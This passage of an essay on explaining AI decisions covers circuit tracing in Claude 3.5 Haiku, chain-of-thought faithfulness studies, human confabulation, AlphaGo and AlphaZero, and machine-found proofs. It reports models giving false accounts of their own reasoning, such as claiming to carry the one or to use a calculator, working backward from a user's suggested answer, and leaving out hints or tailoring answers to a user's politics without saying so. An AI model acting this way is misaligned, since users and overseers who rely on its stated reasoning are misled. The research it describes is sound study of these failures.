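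The stand-in isn't accurate enough to use alone. In tests on a smaller model, using prompts where the original was right but not very sure, the largest stand-in chose the same next token as the original only half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add corrections for the stand-in's errors and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the earlier ones. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the original, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

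With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is an ordinary sum of contributions from earlier parts of the stand-in. Feature s contributes to feature t the amount

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The researchers draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This usually leaves about a tenth of the points, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

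Because the graph describes the stand-in, it's only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or replace a group of features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

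### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path deals with rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path deals only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. (The fuller graph also has a path of medium precision.)

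The feature for the pair works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The model needs an intermediate step like this because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature becomes active when the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. Suppose one feature had to recognise a sum of 5 by adding a score f for the first number to a score g for the second and responding if the total is positive. To respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) to be positive. But f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4) contain the same four scores, so at least one of them must be positive too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

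Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing parts of it in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The mostly intact estimate is better evidence against the model's own account, because in school addition the tens digit depends on the carried 1, so interfering with the last digits should also interfere with the tens.

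The same pair feature also affects predictions in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one of them, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This makes it less likely that the label "6 and 9" just happens to fit one sum.

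The model might have used a different method in the conversation where the researchers asked for an explanation, so they traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same set of features. They think the explanation was wrong because the model learned to add and to explain in different ways. Training on sums adjusted the weights until the answers were right, which produced the two paths. Training on explanations taught it to imitate what people write about sums, and people usually write that they carry the one.

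In *Rationalization*, Upol Ehsan and colleagues deliberately built something similar, a system that commented on a program playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. In a later study by the same group, people generally rated such comments higher than randomly chosen ones. The network that wrote the comments was separate from the program that played the game. A chatbot's rationalisations are harder to notice because the same program produces both the answer and the explanation, and writes "I" in both.

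### What circuit tracing misses

The addition example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's post about the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, says that the developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

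Attention is the biggest gap in these graphs. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model correctly chose B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature that was active on the text after "(B)", but it doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, which is the step that most needs explaining. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through features too and to add this to the graphs.

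The uninterpretable corrections can also hide the explanation. When someone asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the graph showed almost nothing except corrections at the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs normally include only active features, so they can also miss features that matter because they are inactive. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default, and a familiar name turns them off. The model may make up an answer because these features were wrongly turned off.

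Labels are another source of error. The researchers tested their addition features on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and found numerous mistakes in their original labels. For instance, they had labeled the feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be much less reliable for subjects such as refusals, where nobody can list every case.

Other researchers can now check this kind of work. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library that produces the graphs for models with public weights. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia.

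The estimate of a quarter doesn't mean that three quarters of a language model's outputs are a-rational, because the researchers chose the prompts themselves and a better method might explain many of the failures.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when an explanation succeeds, others may fit equally well. One of the tiny networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to do this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

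The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could test every circuit in it by running each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. They found matches for both, 159 in total. This test involves intervening on the network and checking that it responds as the algorithm would, so intervention alone doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

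Larger networks usually had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers accept that a large language model could behave differently from these toy networks, but say somebody would have to show why the problem disappears in the larger model.

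A circuit that can do a job alone may not be the one that does it in the whole network. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues ran their interventions in the whole model, so their results are strong evidence against carrying. They are much weaker evidence against a different description of the two paths. Kantamneni and Tegmark give one, also without a carried 1, in which language models add using repeating waves, as the network that learned modular addition by rotation did. Ameisen and colleagues see their own features as more and less precise versions of that method, although some features, such as one for sums that start with 95, don't fit the waves.

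A user who only wants to predict or control the model may not care which description is right. The XOR researchers take this position seriously, but it suits an engineer better than someone who wants to know how the model produced a particular answer.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The model explained its addition only after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Many models now write a chain of thought before answering, and the answer can depend on that text because the model reads its own earlier tokens. This gives a chain of thought a chance of being faithful that a later explanation doesn't have.

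Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the graph was consistent with this. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. In the third example, the model had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had worked it out, but according to the graph it had divided the user's 4 by 5. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. Changing the suggested answer didn't have this effect on the square root problem, which the model always got right.

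Tracing is too laborious for thousands of answers, so most researchers use a simpler test. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Then they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased models with patterns in the position of the correct answers or with the opinion of a supposed authority, and the models followed these cues without mentioning them. Those models had not been trained to produce long chains of thought.

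In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two models trained this way. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign of honesty. Anthropic also found that models rewarded for exploiting hints during training learned to use them more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

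Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of these kinds were written statements, and they changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it.

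These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young used two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
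|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag containing the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the largest gap, presumably because a model can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Someone who reads this reasoning learns that the hint was there, but may not realise that it changed the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that this is partly because his hints were more explicit. He ran each version of a question only once, so a few of the switches may be due to chance.

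People who use chatbots often see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but 28.6% of the time in their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. The keyword count doesn't show this, because a model can mention a hint without recognising its influence, and answers may leave out the hint because they are short.

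*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the steps it does include may have led to the answer. This is a fair objection to treating every chain of thought that omits the hint as false. But if the hint made the model switch from B to C, an explanation that omits it is unfaithful as an answer to "why C?", even if every step in it affected the result. Whether the steps affect the result has to be tested separately. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them, and according to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

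A more recent experiment resembles the way people now use these models, as agents that read a user's emails and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models with public weights, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives information suggesting whether the user is liberal or conservative, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as an email search. The preference is either stated outright or left for the model to infer from raw messages.

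They counted how often the reasoning included a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user, among answers that agreed with the user's preference. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the preference came from a tool than from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it than when it was explicit. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning had little consistent effect.

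To measure the risk for someone who relies on the reasoning, Gema and colleagues multiplied the share of answers that followed the user's preference by the share of those answers whose reasoning didn't state this. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state it, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth of all answers. Some of these may match the preference by coincidence, in which case there was no influence to disclose. To reduce this problem, they counted only scenarios where the same model took no firm position without the information, but this can't rule out coincidence in a particular answer. They also had a second model judge all the reasoning, and it found stated decisions more often for every model but confirmed the main differences.

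### People who don't know their own causes

People also give false explanations of their own choices without meaning to deceive anyone, which psychologists call confabulation. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers asked whether position might have influenced them.

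Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. They think people instead rely on common ideas about what usually causes such a choice, and explain it correctly when those ideas happen to fit. As evidence, they found that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation tended to name the same causes as the people who had been in it. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues think happened with the sum, since "I carried the one" is also what an outsider would guess.

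The stocking experiment doesn't prove that all the shoppers' reasons were false. A shopper may have examined the last pair longest and found it softer as a result. If she then says she chose it because it felt softer, she may be correctly reporting her motivating reason, and she is wrong only about what produced the feeling. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ruled out this defence for at least some explanations. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice by a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

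### Whether AI should meet a higher standard

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that it would be a double standard to require a detailed account of an algorithm's inner workings, because human minds are opaque too. When a judge explains why she chose a sentence, we accept an explanation in terms of her beliefs, aims and reasons without asking what her neurons were doing. We do this even though psychology gives us grounds to doubt that such explanations are complete or always accurate. Zerilli and his colleagues think we should require the same kind of explanation for an algorithm's decisions.

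This argument works well against the demand for a complete causal account, which neither a judge nor a network can provide in a usable form, but it doesn't excuse false explanations. If a judge said she had relied on a precedent and her notes proved she had never read it, we would not accept her explanation just because human minds are opaque. The model's explanation that it carried the one fails by the same standard, because it describes a step that apparently didn't happen.

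The philosopher Uwe Peters replied in 2022 that people and AI systems aren't equally opaque, because giving a reason changes how a person behaves afterwards. A manager who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience will feel some pressure to treat the next inexperienced candidate the same way, and other people will hold her to what she said. She may have partly invented her explanation, but it becomes a better guide to her decisions because she tries to live up to it. Peters argues that systems which generate explanations for AI lack this self-regulation. They may therefore mislead people, who are used to treating a stated reason as a commitment.

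Johansson and Hall's group later found evidence that fits this view of people. When participants chose again between the same two faces, those who had received the swapped photograph became more likely to prefer the face they had first rejected. Self-regulation of this kind can make a false explanation truer over time, but it doesn't help the candidate the manager has already rejected.

Language models are a harder case for Peters than a separate program that writes explanations. Within a conversation, a model's earlier statements can influence what it does, because they are part of the text it uses to produce its next answer. But writing "carried the 1" didn't change the model's weights, so in a new conversation it would add 36 and 59 by the same two paths as before, unless somebody gave it the old explanation. The company that runs the model can compensate for this by committing itself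 to the stated reason, much as a lender can promise to honour a counterfactual, but the commitment is then the company's rather than the model's.

We also have a practical reason to ask more of a machine than of a person: anyone with access to a language model can delete the hint, run the question again and compare the answers. We often have to take a judge's word for whether a piece of evidence mattered, because nobody can make her forget it and decide the same case again.

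## Go and chess programs whose moves surprised experts

Unlike a chatbot, the Go program AlphaGo did not produce written explanations of its choices. When one of its moves baffled experts in 2016, people had to explain it themselves.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, which means it placed a stone there diagonally next to one of Lee's. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), players use stones on the third line to secure territory and stones on the fourth to gain influence towards the middle. Shoulder hits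 were standard on those lines, but professionals considered them bad play on the fifth.

Many commentators thought the move was a mistake, and *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to answer it. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, according to Press and Golubev's *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026).

The one-in-10,000 figure does not measure how good the move was. AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to predict the winner. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that the probabilities guiding its search came from a network trained on millions of positions from an internet Go server. The figure is presumably that network's estimate of how likely people on the server were to play the move, so it may not apply to the few players at Lee's level.

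AlphaGo then tested moves by simulating how the game might continue. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 if they all lost to 1 if they all won. P is the probability that a human would choose the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 5, and that nearly all the simulations have gone to a popular move with P = 0.3 and Q = 0.1. A move with P = 0.0001, whose Q counts as 0 until a simulation tries it, is first tried after about 46,000 simulations. After that, it needs good results to keep being tried, and AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* similarly reasons that move 37 must have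 had a very high Q to overcome its low P.

*Learning to Play* quotes a later expert commentary that gives a reason for the shoulder hit that Go players can understand. AlphaGo was playing Black, and together with Black's stones on the lower side, the move "creates potential all across the center". According to the commentary, AlphaGo had predicted a different move from Lee and found the shoulder hit only after he played move 36. That describes what happened in the program, while the remark about the centre gives a normative reason, based on the board, which may have had nothing to do with AlphaGo's choice.

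Potential in the centre probably did have something to do with the program's choice of the shoulder hit. Training adjusted the second network to predict winners, so if that potential helps Black win, the network has probably learned to respond to it or to something that tends to accompany it. Training does much less to make a lender's network respond to the reasons that sound sensible for refusing a loan. But many patterns of stones could accompany potential in the centre, and commentators can't tell which of them mattered by studying the game. Somebody would have to change the stones on the lower side and see whether the program still chose the shoulder hit, or interfere with the network's internal activity, as researchers do in circuit tracing.

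We have one faithful explanation that anybody can follow, which is that simulations beginning with this move turned out better than those beginning with other moves. We learn about as little from it as a customer learns from being told that the algorithm's output was "no". Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities until this move convinced him it was creative. But AlphaGo was also calculating probabilities when it chose this move.

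Within months, professionals were experimenting with early moves on the fifth line without waiting for a better explanation. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, mentions a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, which found that the unusual moves of such programs had improved human play. Go players can rely on results because they can try a move in many games, and the most they can lose from a bad move is a game.

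### Finding concepts that nobody had named

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. (A first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, came out in 2023.)

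Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a network with a search. When the network evaluates a position, each layer's activity is a list of numbers, z, which has 16,384 entries in layer 19. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, given by another list, v, that assigns a weight to each entry. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives v·z, which measures how strongly the position shows the concept.

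They didn't need to name a concept in order to find one. They took a position and compared the line of play that the search had chosen with one it had rejected, then solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activities after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, respectively. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small tends to produce directions that use few units. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition trivially, so that solution has to be excluded. Suppose a layer had three units, with activities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the chosen line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0), which counts only the first unit, would satisfy the condition because 0.9 is more than 0.3.

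Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. They also ignored pairs of lines that the program rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

This produces many directions, and many of them are familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Then they applied two filters.

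The first stage tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions showing the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A student trained this way improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and after 50 passes through the training positions it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

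The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reproduced it more accurately than the same number of human ones. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters.

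Schut and colleagues also offer more general evidence that AlphaZero has learned things people haven't. In layer 19 of the network, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, and human games covered 7,857. They argue that the difference doesn't come just from more varied positions, because at the network's input AlphaZero's games covered slightly fewer directions (728 against 730). The count is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the extra directions contain anything useful. The teaching tests are better evidence that AlphaZero has useful knowledge to pass on.

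### Four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each worked through puzzles on three or four concepts in three phases. First they looked for the best move in about four positions per concept. Then they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally they tried new positions that showed the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

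| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant and give it a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls can't average 0.85 with a standard error much below 0.32. With that larger error the gain still looks real, but the evidence for it is weaker. A cruder check ignores the ties and the size of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The researchers describe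 the experiment as a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

A bigger weakness is that the study describes no comparison group for the grandmasters. Some of the AI students trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied a random set of AlphaZero's moves and then took the same test. The grandmasters may therefore have learned something much more general, for instance that the answer to these puzzles tends to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas. That makes the effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

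Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they may not be able to say what they learned. The method doesn't describe the concepts in words, and the researchers struggle to do so. They summarise one concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and admit that it may not be clear what two of their example puzzles have in common. A grandmaster who has picked up such a concept from examples may be like the Dreyfus brothers' expert, who plays well without being able to state a rule. The grandmaster could then find the same move as the program, but there would still be no explanation of it.

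Single moves are often easier to explain than the concept behind them. In one of those two puzzles, the grandmaster developed his bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played it to g5 and retreated it to e3 only after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6. A few moves later White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White is better after this trade because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved. A strong player can check this short explanation with any good program.

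It is less certain that the explanation is also faithful. The line with the queen sacrifice came from AlphaZero's own search, so commentators didn't add the explanation later. But the only reason Schut and colleagues can state exactly for the move is mathematical, that the program picks the highest estimated value at each step, and they say many conceptual explanations may fit the same choice. Their condition on v guarantees that a direction distinguishes chosen lines from rejected ones. To show that AlphaZero used that direction, they would have to suppress it and see whether the move changed, and neither filter does this. Teaching the concept to another network shows that the concept is useful, but not that AlphaZero used it to choose the move.

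### Putting the ideas into words

Press and Golubev have since used eight recent language models to try to explain, in ordinary language, why the chess program Stockfish 18 preferred one move to another. They scored each explanation by whether it still held in positions the language model hadn't seen.

For each of 100 starting positions, the researchers showed the model four positions that could follow from the better move and four that could follow from a worse one. The model had to propose ideas, each written as a small program that returns "true" for the first kind of position and "false" for the second. The researchers then tested each idea on 24 new positions. Eight of these were a third kind, near misses, in which play began with the better move but a later mistake lost the advantage. An idea's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three kinds.

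The models did badly when asked directly. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. Another model, Opus 5, suggested that each side had a queen and at least one rook. This separated the eight examples perfectly, but it was also true of every near miss, so it scored zero. An explanation can thus fit the case in front of us and have nothing to do with why the move is good.

The models did better when Press and Golubev first had them collect ideas that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, occurred in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. Fable 5 had the best result of the eight, averaging 29.6% when it chose from its own collection. The method also produced useful ideas in Go.

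Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the new kind in 59.9% of 232 judgements. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Press and Golubev say they don't test whether the explanations reproduce Stockfish's internal reasoning. They measure how good a normative reason is, and even by that measure most of the explanations are poor. This makes it hard to share the optimism of *AI Finds A Way* that people will learn from superhuman models that can now explain their reasoning in English.

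### Whether there is anything to translate

In *Beyond Human* (2021), the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues that the abstractions of deep networks are incommensurable with ours, meaning that no common standard exists for comparing them. Her opening example is AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. She then turns to a network that reads handwriting. A person recognises a zero as an upright oval, while the network detects complicated patterns of light and dark pixels that, Fazi says, no human would or could have picked out. She argues that communicating an abstraction requires some common experience, and that people share none with a machine.

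Fazi takes the term "incommensurable" from Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who applied it to successive scientific theories. Kuhn distinguished translating a term from interpreting it. Modern chemistry has no equivalent for "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, so nobody can translate the word, but a historian can learn how those chemists used it and explain it to others. Fazi thinks that research on explainable AI confuses translation with interpretation and looks for translations. She calls deep networks "a-logical" because they work by calculation but people cannot at present express what they do. This is close to a-rationality. She concludes that we risk opening the black box and finding nothing to translate, because a human representation was never possible.

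This is too strong as a general claim about game programs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal activity, although the program had never seen a human game. AlphaZero and a grandmaster have the same board, rules and goal, which seems to be enough for both to arrive at some of the same ideas, even if Fazi is right that people and programs have no experience of life in common.

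A later result is more favourable to her. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. So the familiar concepts mostly fade before the network produces a move. Whatever replaces them may still be understandable, since the test can only detect concepts people already know. The network also drops to nearly amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so some of what it has learned may be specific to familiar positions.

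The grandmasters' results fit Kuhn's distinction quite well. Schut and colleagues could not translate AlphaZero's concepts into words, but they gave the players examples of their use, and the players apparently began to apply them, much as a historian learns "phlogiston" from old books. If so, people could learn something AlphaZero had learned, even though no existing term matched it. Fazi could reply that a grandmaster might arrive at AlphaZero's move through a different idea, without sharing the abstraction behind it, and the scores don't rule this out.

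The results also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction, and kept only those that another version of AlphaZero could learn. They discarded 97.6% at that stage, but this figure doesn't measure how much is beyond human understanding, because it includes ideas that the other version already knew. If AlphaZero does have concepts that no person could learn, this method would probably have left them out.

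## Mathematical proofs found by machine

Nobody has proved that AlphaZero's bishop move is the best one, because chess has too many continuations to check. A mathematical proof can settle whether a result is right, and readers can check it without knowing how anyone found it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2^67 − 1, a number with 21 digits, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors had reportedly taken him years, but anyone could confirm them by long multiplication. The multiplication would be just as convincing if a machine had found the factors by a method nobody could follow.

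### How mathematicians find theorems

Füchslin and Flumini use mathematics as an example of an arational process with a rational product. Mathematicians usually guess a statement first and then try to prove it, rather than working through possible proofs to see what they establish. Some guesses come from patterns in numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (10 = 3 + 7, for example). Others come from pictures, such as the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Most people find this obvious, but it is hard to prove from first principles, so their confidence in it can't come from the proof.

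The search for a proof is just as informal. A mathematician starts with a rough idea and works through sketches. She may find a counterexample and change the conjecture, or drop it because the corrected version no longer seems interesting. Füchslin and Flumini argue that only the finished proof can meet their conditions for a rational description, because the search has no clear language or fixed rules and nobody can formally verify a half-finished idea. They conclude that an artificial mathematician working in the same way would also need to make arational decisions. In 2022 they expected deep neural networks to be a core part of such a machine, but weren't sure that existing techniques would be enough.

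Their conclusion applies only to machines that work roughly as people do. A program could instead list every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a proof. This method follows a simple written rule and would eventually find a proof of any provable statement. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, and most interesting proofs are much longer, so a practical program has to guess which attempts are promising.

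### What Lean checks

A proof in a journal leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, so referees sometimes miss a mistake. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines write out a statement and its proof in full formal detail. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If the kernel has no faults, a proof it accepts is valid regardless of who or what produced it.

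Users still have to check that the author hasn't added a new axiom or used "sorry", a command that lets an author leave a gap in the proof. Software can easily find both. It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose somebody formalised Goldbach's conjecture with a definition of "prime" that included every odd number. Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number greater than 2 is 1 plus an odd number, but the theorem would no longer be about primes.

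Real mistakes can be harder to spot. If Lean treats 3 and 5 as natural numbers, then 3 − 5 is 0, and by convention dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. When OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, thezvi warned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the proofs didn't guarantee that all ten results proved what they claimed to, though they looked good so far. A person has to read each formal statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel can't check whether they express the intended claim. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

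### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, mostly by one fixed procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. These figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the work because they don't have the model. They don't have the prompts either, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

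The claimed solutions to famous problems include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. International Business Times reported that the mathematical community had not confirmed them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and adds that a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

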